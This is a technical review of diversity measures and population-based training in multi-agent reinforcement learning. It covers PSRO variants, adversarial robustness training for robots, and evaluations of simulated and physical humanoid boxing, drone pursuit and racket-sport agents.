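One way to compare policies is by their results. In a payoff matrix M, row i is the payoff vector of policy i, its average result against each member of the population. Perez Nieves and colleagues measure the similarity of these vectors with the matrix

L = M × Mᵀ

To find L(i, j), multiply the results of policies i and j against each opponent and add up the products. Now imagine drawing a random subset of the population, where the probability of each subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers it. This determinant is the squared volume that the payoff vectors span. Two policies with similar results span little area, so they seldom appear in the same draw. Diversity is the average number of policies in a draw:

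diversity = trace of [I − (L + I)⁻¹]

Here I is the identity matrix, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In rock-paper-scissors, rock alone has a diversity of 0. Rock and paper have perpendicular payoff vectors, so the four possible draws (nothing, rock, paper or both) are equally likely and the diversity is 1. All three moves together have a diversity of 1.5. Adding a second copy of rock adds no new behaviour but raises the diversity to 1.67, because every payoff vector gains an entry for the extra opponent.

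An older measure, effective diversity, counts only wins between policies that the equilibrium uses. If σ(i) is the equilibrium probability of policy i, then

effective diversity = sum over i and j of σ(i) × σ(j) × max(M(i, j), 0)

Training for this measure encourages building on policies' strengths and ignoring their weaknesses. Perez Nieves and colleagues show this problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has a fourth move, which beats each of the other three by 0.4 points. The fourth move is the only unexploitable policy in the game, but a population that starts with one of the usual moves never discovers it, because the usual moves beat one another by a full point.

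Perez Nieves and colleagues added their own diversity measure to PSRO and tested it on a table of results between 888 policies from AlphaStar's training. Their version reached a lower exploitability than the other methods while using fewer than 50 of the policies. The test treated the table as the whole game, so it did not measure exploitability by StarCraft strategies outside the table.

### Diversity in behaviour

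Two policies can get the same results for different reasons, and a small change in behaviour, such as one wrong turn in a maze, can greatly change the result. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures behaviour and results separately.

Their behavioural measure compares how often each combination of situation and action comes up. Let ρ(π, σ) be these frequencies when the population's current mixture π plays the opponent's mixture σ. For a new policy π′,

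behavioural diversity = D(ρ(π′, σ) ‖ ρ(π, σ))

where D is a measure of the difference between two distributions. Nobody can calculate this exactly in a large game. Liu and colleagues instead train one network to copy the outputs of another, random network on familiar situations and actions. The copy makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones, and the new policy earns a bonus in proportion to the error.

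The second measure, response diversity, is the squared distance between the new policy's payoff vector a and the nearest mixture of the existing payoff vectors. If A is the existing payoff matrix and β is a set of mixing probabilities,

response diversity = min over β of ‖Aᵀβ − a‖²

The new policy maximises its ordinary reward plus a weighted bonus for each kind of diversity. Liu and colleagues add response diversity last, because a policy that starts badly can make its results more unusual by losing more.

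*A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses several of these measures with one formula. It describes each policy by a list of features, builds a matrix of similarities between policies, and sums a function f(λ) over the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which show how widely the features spread in different directions. If the features are payoff vectors and f(λ) = λ/(1 + λ), the formula gives the determinant-based measure. For exploitability, the choice of features matters more than the choice of f, because no f can recover a difference that the features leave out.

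### More diverse but no closer to equilibrium

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a population can become more diverse in its results without getting closer to equilibrium. One of its examples is a symmetric game with five moves. The table shows which moves beat which, with the points at stake in brackets. C and D draw with each other.

| Move | Beats | Loses to |
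|---|---|---|
| A | None | B (1), C (0.5), D (1), E (4) |
| B | A (1), C (0.5) | D (1), E (4) |
| C | A (0.5), E (4) | B (0.5) |
| D | A (1), B (1) | E (4) |
| E | A (4), B (4), D (4) | C (4) |

Suppose the population contains moves A and B, and a researcher can add either C or D. C earns 0.5 against A and −0.5 against B, the same as a player would earn on average by tossing a coin to choose between A and B. D earns 1 against both, which no mixture of A and B can do, so only D adds something new when moves are judged by their results.

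E is the danger to this population. It wins 4 points from A, B and D but loses 4 to C. The next table compares the two additions. Its last column gives the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population can achieve. Yao and colleagues call half this figure population exploitability.

| Population | Determinant-based diversity | Response diversity of the new move | Population exploitability |
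|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | – | 4 |
| A, B and C | 1.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A, B and D | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

Both measures rank D above C, although D gives no protection. With C, the player can choose B a third of the time and C two thirds of the time, which limits every opponent to an average win of at most a third of a point. The measures don't capture C's value because they use only results against A and B, whereas exploitability depends on every possible opponent, including E.

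### Measuring the range of possible strategies

Yao and colleagues propose measuring diversity by what policies do instead. They call the set of all mixtures a player can make from the stored policies the policy hull. A new policy π is diverse if it is far from everything in this hull, and training maximises

u(π, σ) + λ × min over π′ in the hull of [average over situations s of KL(π(s) ‖ π′(s))]

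The first term is the payoff against the opponent's current mixture σ. The second, weighted by λ, measures how differently the policy chooses actions from the nearest mixture the player can already form. This second term is zero for a policy the player could already imitate by mixing, but positive for a policy such as C, which produces familiar results through new actions.

Enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability, but it may not lower it either. In the example, adding D creates new mixtures but leaves population exploitability at 4. The new measure counts C as different, but it cannot show that C is more useful than D.

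Yao and colleagues also proved that if training always finds the policy with the highest combined score, the hull keeps growing until it contains an equilibrium. Ordinary PSRO has a similar guarantee in finite games when its best responses are exact. In practice, then, the diversity term may help by reaching an equilibrium sooner or by doing better when best responses are only approximate, but experiments are needed to establish this.

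### How much the diversity terms help

A common test is the non-transitive mixture game. Each player chooses a point on a plane with seven humps, and each hump beats three others and loses to the other three. A good strategy stays near the humps but covers all of them. Yao and colleagues varied the diversity weight λ in this game and in Leduc poker, and measured the exploitability of the final mixture. When λ is zero, their method is ordinary PSRO.

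| Weight on diversity | Mixture game | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.409 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | – | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.664 |
| 50 | 0.082 | – |

A moderate weight on the diversity term removed nearly all the exploitability in the mixture game and about 40 per cent of it in Leduc poker. A weight of 5 still worked well in the mixture game, but in Leduc poker it was worse than having no diversity term. Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing the weight in advance. They could find a good weight for these games because they could calculate exploitability, which is impossible in most games where people would want to use the method.

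Exploitability was not calculated for eight-card Goofspiel, but the method won 58 per cent of games against PSRO and 63 per cent against Pipeline PSRO, which trains several best responses in parallel.

Liu and colleagues' own results for the mixture game are less favourable to diversity. In the table below, the middle column gives the exploitability of the equilibrium mixture each method produced, and the last column gives the loss of the best mixture in the population against the strongest opponents in their test.

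| Method | Equilibrium mixture | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| With response diversity | 0.138 | 0.124 |
| With behavioural diversity | 0.411 | 0.126 |
| With both | 0.133 | 0.122 |

Almost all the improvement came from Pipeline PSRO, to which Liu and colleagues added the diversity terms. Behavioural diversity alone produced a population about as good as the others, but its equilibrium mixture was three times as exploitable. A much less exploitable mixture of the same policies existed, but the usual method of choosing a mixture did not find it. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for judging populations by their best mixture, though anyone who has to play the game still needs a way to identify it.

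In a full eleven-a-side football simulator, the method beat the other methods in about 60 per cent of matches and had the largest goal difference against built-in opponents. The experiment did not measure exploitability, because an approximate best response could be quite inaccurate in such a complex game.

### Choosing policies by the protection they add

If the aim is to lower population exploitability, a researcher can estimate it directly instead of using diversity as a stand-in. Zhang and colleagues do this in Global PSRO. Each round has two stages:

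1. Train a batch of candidate policies against different mixtures of the current population. One mixture comes from an ordinary meta-strategy and the rest are random.
2. For each candidate, estimate how exploitable the best mixture would be if the candidate joined. Keep the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that training found against its best mixture.

In the five-move game, an accurate estimate would rank C above D because the second stage searches for opponents outside the population and would find E. One network plays as all the candidates and another plays as all the test opponents, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

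Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with ordinary PSRO and with Yao and colleagues' diversity method, counting the games used to test candidates as part of the budget. The largest game was Goofspiel with 13 cards. The table shows estimated population exploitability early in training and at the end, for four ways of weighting the opponents.

| Opponent weighting | PSRO, 19 million steps | With diversity, 19 million | PSRO, 154 million steps | With diversity, 154 million |
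|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The diversity term made the population more exploitable early on under all four weightings. By the end, it had clearly reduced exploitability under two of them, and the differences under the other two were within the variation between runs. Global PSRO's exploitability was 0.305 early on and 0.046 at the end, which is less than a third of the diversity method's best figure.

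Zhang and colleagues also added a diversity term to Global PSRO's first stage, weighted differently for each candidate. It helped most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains in the other games. In a separate test, they generated candidates as usual but picked one at random, and Global PSRO lost much of its advantage. A varied set of candidates was therefore of limited use without a good way to choose between them.

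The exploitability figures for Goofspiel are estimates from trained opponents, and Global PSRO chooses its policies using the same kind of estimate. If the opponents used in training and evaluation fail to find the same weakness, it could remain in the final policy without showing up in the results. In the smaller games, where Zhang and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly, Global PSRO also did best in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but PSRO was slightly better in tiny Kuhn poker.

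### Opponents that pose different challenges

Evolutionary computation has a related approach called quality diversity, which looks for many good solutions that behave differently. A standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution in each. This is harder in a competitive game, because an agent's behaviour and score both depend on its opponent. In a game where a cat chases a mouse, for example, the cat may score well only because the mouse is bad at escaping.

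*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) improves a method that evolves two sides in turn. After each round, the best solutions from one side become the fixed opponents for the other. The original version chose these opponents by their behaviour. In one of the new versions, every candidate plays all the opponents from the previous round, and the method describes it by how well it did against each. In a cat-and-mouse game, one cat might find mouse 1 easiest and mouse 2 hardest, while another finds the reverse. The method groups cats that rank the mice similarly and keeps the best of each group, so that the next mice face different kinds of challenge.

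Anne and colleagues compared selection by tournament with selection by behaviour in Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders. Selection by tournament gave better and more varied solutions. Their measures of quality and variety come from a tournament between the solutions that the different versions produced, so they cannot detect a weakness that none of those solutions exploits. The rankings have the same limit as payoff vectors in the five-move game, because two cats can have identical rankings of the current mice and still perform differently against a new one.

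### Attacking a policy trained against a population

The most direct test is to train one policy against a population, freeze it, and train a new adversary to beat it. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran this test in two simple games. They alternated between training the policy against the whole population and training the population against the policy. The members of the population differed only in their random seeds.

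In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Czempin and Gleave trained victims by self-play and against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. They trained five victims of each kind and attacked each one three times. Each victim trained for 25 million timesteps, and each adversary for up to 50 million.

The average adversary needed fewer than 15 million timesteps to outperform a self-play victim. Training the victim against a larger population generally delayed this, and with 80 opponents the adversary needed almost twice as many timesteps. But each of those opponents also trained for as many timesteps as the victim, so the defence took about 2 billion timesteps in total, 81 times as many as self-play.

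Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, so the defence delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average result got worse after about 20 million timesteps, and self-play looked safer by the end of training. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against these victims was unstable. An attacker could avoid the decline by keeping the best version of its adversary. The self-play victims also varied widely in how exploitable they were, and some were hard to exploit without a special defence.

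In the second game, Simple Push, the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The usual attack failed until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other any of 50 symbols, which had no effect on the game and which an ideal player would ignore. An adversary playing as the defender then earned almost twice the normal return against an aggressor trained by self-play.

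Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness. Under attack, it did about as well as a self-play aggressor does against its ordinary opponent, and an adversary trained for twice as long as the aggressor gained only a small advantage. Training against 16 opponents worked no better than training against two. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. That fits Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem, in which the population size needed depends on how many strategies can beat one another in cycles.

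### Different seeds can learn the same behaviour

Eighty opponents that differ only in their seeds may not play 80 different strategies. Czempin and Gleave did not measure how varied their opponents were, and they suggest that fewer might be enough if training made them as different as possible.

Better evidence comes from cooperative games, in which an agent has to work with unfamiliar partners. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) studied Overcooked, where two cooks load onions into pots, wait for the soup and serve it. Partners trained by self-play from separate seeds mostly learned to fetch onions. An agent trained with these partners rarely had to fetch onions itself, and when it later met partners who did not fetch them, it never loaded any. It scored zero with its worst test partner. Adding half-trained versions of the training partners to vary their skill did not help.

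PopGen creates variety by having a language model write descriptions of different ways to play and then turn each one into a program. Its diversity measure works on the descriptions. It converts each one into a vector e of length 1, so that similar meanings have similar vectors, and averages the distance between every pair:

distance between i and j = √(2 × [1 − eᵢ · eⱼ])

An agent trained with PopGen partners averaged 31 points with its worst test partner in Overcooked, compared with 11 for the best alternative. The standard deviation across the five runs was 45, so some runs scored poorly. In a game where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks, agents trained with self-play partners again scored zero with their worst test partner. Agents trained with PopGen partners scored 1.41, barely above the 1.40 from a method that trains partners to be incompatible with one another.

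Teiletche and colleagues also separated the effect of diversity from that of population size. They always trained the agent with eight partners in Overcooked, but varied the number of distinct programs from one to eight, using copies to fill the remaining places. With one or two distinct programs, the agent scored around zero with its worst test partner, but with three or more, it averaged as much as 39. Measured diversity levelled off at about four programs, and most of the improvement in average reward had occurred by then.

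A more diverse training population does not always help, even when the goal is to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners and opponents. *Quantifying the Effects of Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (McKee et al., 2022) measured how differently the members of a population act in the same situations. Larger populations were more diverse by this measure, but training with a more diverse population improved agents' performance in only some of the cases tested.

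## What does the evidence from robots show?

In early studies, robotics researchers used trained opponents to simulate disturbances, such as a slippery floor or a gust of wind. More recently, they have had robots compete against each other in boxing, pursuit and racket sports. In both kinds of study, a robot can fail simply by falling over, so its win rate may reflect its balance more than its strategy.

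### Disturbances as an opponent

Developers usually train robot policies in a simulator, where falls do no damage. A policy that works there may fail on the real machine because the friction or the robot's mass is slightly different. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating every such difference as an extra force. High friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground.

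They therefore trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot at chosen points, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, which makes the game zero-sum. Training alternates between the two policies, starting with the robot's, and keeps one fixed while improving the other. Unlike the opponents in Gleave and colleagues' simulated sports, this adversary has no body and can apply forces that no real opponent could.

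In one of the five MuJoCo tasks, a cart has to keep a pole upright. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was vertical, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep it from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without one. Without any disturbance, the best policy trained with an adversary scored 7 to 8 per cent more than the best ordinary policy in two of the walking and running tasks, and about the same in the other three. The policies trained with an adversary also coped better with changes in mass and friction. In a further test, the researchers froze the policies and trained a new adversary against each one. The policies that had trained with an adversary again did better, but the new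 adversaries were similar to the ones they had practised against.

### One adversary or several

A policy can also overfit to a single adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to walk east in a side wind. If the wind always pushes it south with a force of 1, the robot learns to push north with equal force and stays on course. If the wind then drops, the robot's own push drives it off course. If the wind reverses, the total sideways force is 2, whereas a robot that ignored the wind would never face more than 1.

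Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. If J(π, φ) is the robot's return with policy π against adversary φ, the aim with n adversaries is

max over π of (1/n) × sum over i of [min over φᵢ of J(π, φᵢ)]

If every adversary found the most damaging pushes possible, all n terms would be equal, and the population would be no better than one perfect adversary. Any benefit must therefore come from imperfect training, in which adversaries that start from different random weights find different weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge having no convincing theory of why several adversaries help.

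The experiments tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged "half-cheetah" and four-legged ant. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs on eight held-out combinations of friction settings. The last row gives results for domain randomisation, a common method in which the simulator sets friction and mass at random in each training episode.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
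|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries worked clearly better than training against one for the hopper, somewhat better for the half-cheetah and about the same for the ant. Domain randomisation did best on the hopper and the ant but badly on the half-cheetah, where the policy learned to do well at low friction at the expense of everything else. In a separate test with the hopper, results improved up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it, though Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline.

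They also ran a cross-play test by swapping adversaries between training runs. Policies trained with one adversary scored well against their own but very poorly against those from other runs, while policies trained with three did well against both. The three adversaries might have been weaker, but that is less likely to be the whole explanation because the policies trained with them also did better on unfamiliar friction. The test could still have missed weaknesses, because none of the swapped adversaries had trained against the policy it faced.

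*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) added a test missing from earlier work. It froze each policy and trained new adversaries to minimise the policy's reward, using ten random seeds. Policies trained with one adversary withstood random noise fairly well, but policies trained with a group were better at resisting a learned attack. The method updated only the most damaging adversaries in the group. A version that updated all of them did poorly even against the most damaging adversary in its own group, so having more adversaries was not enough by itself.

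An adversary can also be a second robot. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), one robot arm tries to pick up a block while another interferes, sometimes by pushing the block off the table. Against a trained interfering arm, a policy that had practised with an adversary succeeded about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for an ordinary policy. An interfering arm that moved at random did much less harm.

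*Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that training can become unstable when the adversary learns faster than the robot. *LiRA* (2024), a rare example of adversarial training on a physical robot, adjusts the adversary's strength automatically. Over about 80 minutes, the method kept disturbances small while the robot learned to walk, then made them stronger. The robot learned to relax its joints and walk with a strong push instead of resisting it. The test used virtual forces that followed a regular cycle, so it does not show how the robot would perform against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

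### RoboStriker

Humanoid boxing is a closer parallel to the games in earlier sections, because both sides have bodies and both are trying to win. It is hard to learn from scratch, since most combinations of joint positions make a humanoid fall. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, dealt with this in August 2026 by teaching a robot to move before teaching it to fight. They used the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, and trained it in four steps:

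1. A tracking policy learns to copy about 30 minutes of recorded boxing, half of it mirror images of the other half.
2. A second network compresses these movements into codes of 32 numbers, and a decoder turns each code back into joint positions that suit the robot's current posture.
3. A boxing policy learns to choose codes that land punches on an opponent that stands still.
4. Two boxing policies train against each other by neural fictitious self-play, still choosing codes instead of joint positions.

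Yin and colleagues compared RoboStriker with eight alternatives in simulation, running more than 80,000 bouts per pair. A robot loses when any part of its body except its feet touches the ground. RoboStriker won 76 per cent of bouts against plain self-play and 69 per cent against fictitious self-play without an average-policy network. That version of fictitious self-play beat plain self-play in 62 per cent of bouts. All three methods used the same movement codes, so the differences come mainly from the choice of training opponents and the policy averaging.

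The movement codes had a larger effect. A policy that controlled the joints directly lost every bout to RoboStriker. When that policy was also given a reward for human-like movement, RoboStriker still won 92.5 per cent of bouts.

Yin and colleagues attribute the weakness of plain self-play to cycling and forgetting. Their cross-play results do little to test this explanation, because the nine finished policies can be ranked so that each beats all those below it. A better test would match each policy against its own earlier versions, as Vinyals and colleagues did for AlphaStar.

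RoboStriker beat all eight alternatives, so it was the dominant policy in this pool. The study did not include an exploiter trained against it.

### Why X-Box beat RoboStriker

Three months later, *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reported a win rate of 97.6 per cent over 16,384 simulated bouts against RoboStriker. X-Box trains one set of networks to control four models of humanoid. A low-level controller handles balance and movement, and a boxing policy chooses from 17 commands: stand idle, step in one of four directions, throw one of six punches, turn left or right, or dodge in one of four ways. The controller finishes each movement before the policy can choose another.

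The boxing policies come from ten rounds of PSRO, with projected replicator dynamics setting the meta-strategy. X-Box draws one policy before each bout and uses it throughout. The new policies are only approximate best responses, partly because the payoff matrix counts wins and losses, while the training reward also includes points for facing the opponent, keeping the right distance and varying the punches.

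X-Box differs from RoboStriker in its controller, its commands and its training opponents, so the 97.6 per cent figure does not show how much PSRO contributed. Liu and colleagues built a second opponent that used X-Box's controller and commands but trained it by neural fictitious self-play, with the same amount of training. X-Box won 63.6 per cent of bouts against it. The table shows how the bouts ended, with the few draws counted as losses.

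| Outcome for X-Box | Against RoboStriker | Against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Won, opponent fell | 90.9% | 3.0% |
| Won, opponent left the arena | 6.7% | 20.1% |
| Won on points | 0.01% | 40.4% |
| Lost by falling | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Lost by leaving the arena | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Lost on points | 0% | 28.8% |

Nearly all of the wins over RoboStriker came from falls. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because RoboStriker's policy has to balance and fight at the same time, while X-Box's controller handles balance. Unfamiliar bodies cannot fully explain the results, because X-Box also won all 1,024 bouts when both sides used the G1, the one robot model for which Yin and colleagues designed RoboStriker, and 96 per cent of those wins came from falls.

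The comparison with the baseline is a much better test of PSRO, and X-Box's advantage there was modest. More than half of it came from opponents leaving the arena. The share of bouts X-Box won this way was 16 percentage points higher than the share it lost this way. The equivalent margin for bouts decided on score was 12 points, while falls slightly favoured the baseline. X-Box may have used good tactics to drive its opponent out, but the baseline may also have been bad at staying inside. The baseline left the arena most often when it used the Adam Pro, one of the four robots, and in one pairing this ended 63 per cent of bouts.

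X-Box also lost three of the 16 match-ups. X-Box won 46 per cent of bouts when both sides used the G1. When one side used the G1 and the other the X2, another of the four robots, it won 42 per cent with the G1 and 33 per cent with the X2. The baseline did better in this pairing with either robot, so one robot's physical advantage cannot explain the result. Liu and colleagues explain that PSRO trained each policy to do well on average across all the match-ups, so a policy can still lose some of them.

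With so many bouts, chance has little effect on the comparison between these particular policies. But the bouts cannot show how much the result would change if both sides trained again from different random seeds. Liu and colleagues describe X-Box's mixture as an approximate equilibrium, but they did not test this by freezing the mixture and training a new opponent against it.

### Seven minutes of training without a population

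*HoloBoxing* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to box in simulation without a population. It started with HoloMotion v2, an existing controller that can make the robot perform a wide range of movements. A small boxing policy sets target positions for the pelvis, wrists and ankles over the next tenth of a second, and the controller moves the robot to follow them. The policy first imitates recorded movements, then practises against a passive opponent, and finally trains against a fixed copy of itself saved at the end of that practice. Training the boxing policy takes seven minutes on one graphics card, not counting the controller's own training or data preparation.

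Six policies competed in a league, with ten bouts per pair. They included a longer-trained version of HoloBoxing, two versions with a component removed, RoboStriker, and GGSD, another published boxing policy.

| Policy | Elo rating | Won–lost–drawn | Hits landed and taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoloBoxing, 21 minutes | 1669 | 41–3–6 | 327 and 64 |
| HoloBoxing, 7 minutes | 1541 | 26–17–7 | 76 and 196 |
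| RoboStriker | 1524 | 28–22–0 | 337 and 29 |
| GGSD | 1476 | 20–25–5 | 69 and 155 |
| HoloBoxing without the movement decoder | 1428 | 4–22–24 | 3 and 165 |
| HoloBoxing without imitation | 1362 | 4–34–12 | 0 and 203 |

The seven-minute version of HoloBoxing is rated above RoboStriker but lost to it by six bouts to four. Half of its 26 wins were against the two reduced versions of itself, and it won 13 bouts and lost 17 against the other three opponents, so a different choice of league members could have reversed the order. The rating difference is also tiny, equivalent to HoloBoxing winning 52 per cent of bouts against RoboStriker. Ten bouts are far too few to distinguish a 52 per cent win rate from a 40 per cent one.

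The 21-minute version is much stronger, although it too trained only against a frozen copy of itself. Ma and colleagues do not list its results against each opponent, but we can partly infer them from the totals. It lost three bouts in the whole league, two of them to the seven-minute version, so it lost at most one to RoboStriker. RoboStriker had no draws, so the 21-minute version must have beaten it at least nine times out of ten. In this league, at least, fictitious self-play did not make up for RoboStriker's other disadvantages.

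Falls were probably one reason RoboStriker lost 22 of its 50 bouts despite landing more than ten times as many hits as it took. Under the league's rules, a robot that stays down for three seconds loses the bout regardless of the score. Against the seven-minute version, RoboStriker landed 85 hits and took four, yet lost four times. It also fought without any retraining, in an arena and with robot settings chosen by the HoloBoxing team, which may have made it less stable.

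A good controller is not enough to box well. The two reduced versions used the same controller as the winner, but each won only four of 50 bouts. Each version came from a single training run, so the exact contribution of each component is uncertain.

### The physical bouts

Both RoboStriker and X-Box have run on real robots. Yin and colleagues had two G1 robots box in a room with motion-capture cameras. They reported that the robots stayed stable through repeated contact, but they did not report win rates.

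Liu and colleagues recorded 18 physical bouts with the G1 and the larger group's A3 robot. Some bouts were between two copies of X-Box, and the rest were between X-Box and the baseline. RoboStriker did not take part. Each robot wore a tracker on its back and sent its fist positions to its opponent, so neither had to detect the other's punches visually.

The robots could not measure the force of the punches they received. In simulation a punch scores only if it is hard and fast enough, so the researchers had no equivalent score for the physical bouts. No robot fell, and the paper reports no physical win rates. The bouts therefore do not test whether PSRO produces better boxers on real robots.

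The absence of falls is encouraging, but 18 bouts is a small sample. If each bout had a 15 per cent chance of a fall, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. In simulation, falls decided only about 7 per cent of bouts between X-Box and the baseline, so 18 bouts without a fall would not be surprising.

Liu and colleagues compared how the robots spent their time in simulation and in reality, rather than their results. The A3 running X-Box punched for 43 per cent of the time in simulation but 30 per cent in reality, while its idle time rose from 36 to 49 per cent. The G1's punching time fell from 45 to 22 per cent. One reason is that the tracking system sometimes lost a moving robot, and the controller kept the robot idle until tracking recovered. Simulated win rates are based on policies that always have their opponent's position. These robots did not always have it,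 and an opponent that learned to block the tracker could exploit the pauses.

### Drones with nets

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) studied three drones that try to catch a fourth in nets within ten seconds. They trained both sides with half self-play and half prioritised fictitious self-play, a mixture Vinyals and colleagues had also tested for AlphaStar. Training took about five and a half hours on one computer.

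The researchers then played different pursuers and evaders against one another in simulation, with 10,000 games per pair. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader without crashing, with one column for each way of making the evader.

| Pursuers | Hand-written rules | Trained against fixed rules | Self-play | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 71.9% | 47.0% | 64.7% | 20.0% |
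| Trained against fixed rules | 65.2% | 43.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Self-play | 69.3% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Prioritised | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Pursuers from prioritised training did best against every evader, including those they had not trained with. Prioritised training also produced the evader that the other pursuers found hardest to catch. Gavin and Bronz conclude that training against fixed rules leads to overfitting, and the drop from 65.2 to 3.5 per cent fits that conclusion. But the pursuers trained against the rule-based evader were also worse at catching it than pursuers from the other two training methods were, so they had not learned a best response even to their own opponent.

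Flying skill affects the outcome of these games. When pursuers trained against fixed rules played the best evader, 84 per cent of games ended with a pursuer crashing. The evader received no reward for making pursuers crash, so the crashes are probably a side effect of its agility. The drones knew each other's exact positions and flew in an empty arena, and the evader was discouraged from leaving a small central zone. The cross-play table covers only simulated flights and includes no evader trained afterwards to escape the frozen pursuers.

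Another pursuit study examined how to use a stored set of policies after training. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, trained a separate team of pursuers for each of several evaders, which ranged from a simple one to others trained to beat increasingly sophisticated pursuers. A selector trained to maximise reward did better than guessing which evader was present and playing the matching response. The selector often chose a different response, even though it could have used the guessing strategy.

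Kalanther and colleagues give two reasons. First, while the evader's identity is uncertain, the best response to the most likely one may be disastrous against the others. Second, switching policies during a chase creates situations that none of the policies were trained on. The test evaders came from the set that the pursuers had trained for, so the selector's advantage may not extend to a new kind of evader.

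### Soccer and racket sports

*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on robot soccer, including a physical two-legged robot that adapts its tactics to its opponent and a simulated team that learned to move before learning to play together. Its short summary of this work does not describe the training opponents or any test against an exploiter. The summary is therefore evidence that competitive learning can work on hardware, but not that the resulting policies are hard to exploit.

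Dong and colleagues trained a G1 robot to play table tennis, and they separated strategy from movement more cleanly than the boxing studies did. The robot first learned to return the ball to a chosen spot on the table. The researchers then froze this skill and trained a second policy to choose among nine landing zones, using self-play against a periodically updated copy.

In simulation, both players had the same movement skill and differed only in how they chose targets, so the differences in results must come from strategy. The learned strategy won 89 per cent of points against a player that always aimed for the centre, 82 per cent against one that chose at random, and 73 per cent against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible.

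However, all three opponents follow fixed rules, and none predicts where the ball will go. In these games the learned policy was deterministic, always choosing the zone it rated highest. It also tended to aim away from both its opponent and its own previous target. An opponent that learned these habits might start moving before the robot hit the ball, but Dong and colleagues did not train such an opponent.

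The physical robot beat a recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. If those scores are in order, the human came closer each game, much as professionals did against ROA-Star. Three games against one person are too few to tell whether the human was learning to exploit the robot. The robot relied on external cameras to track the ball and the player.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) compared two ways of choosing a learner's opponents from its past versions in a badminton simulator. After three million training steps against mostly recent versions, the learner had almost stopped improving. When Ding switched it to a broader mixture that included much older versions, it kept improving until about five or six million steps. This difference appeared in the average over five training runs, though individual runs varied.

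Ding also played saved versions from one run against one another. Later versions usually won, but some struggled against particular older ones, which suggests that playing style mattered as well as strength. The ratings came from these matches, not from matches against a new exploiter, and the study used no physical robot. Its rallies were shorter than those in a collection of professional matches, perhaps because the simulated players move and hit more simply than people do.

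### How hard would an exploiter be to train?

None of the three boxing studies reports training an exploiter against a finished boxer, but HoloBoxing suggests that this would take little computation. In its final stage, which takes less than five minutes, a policy trains against a frozen copy that has only practised against a passive opponent. Using RoboStriker, whose trained network is public, as the frozen opponent would train an exploiter against it. This might take more training, since RoboStriker is a much stronger opponent than the copy.

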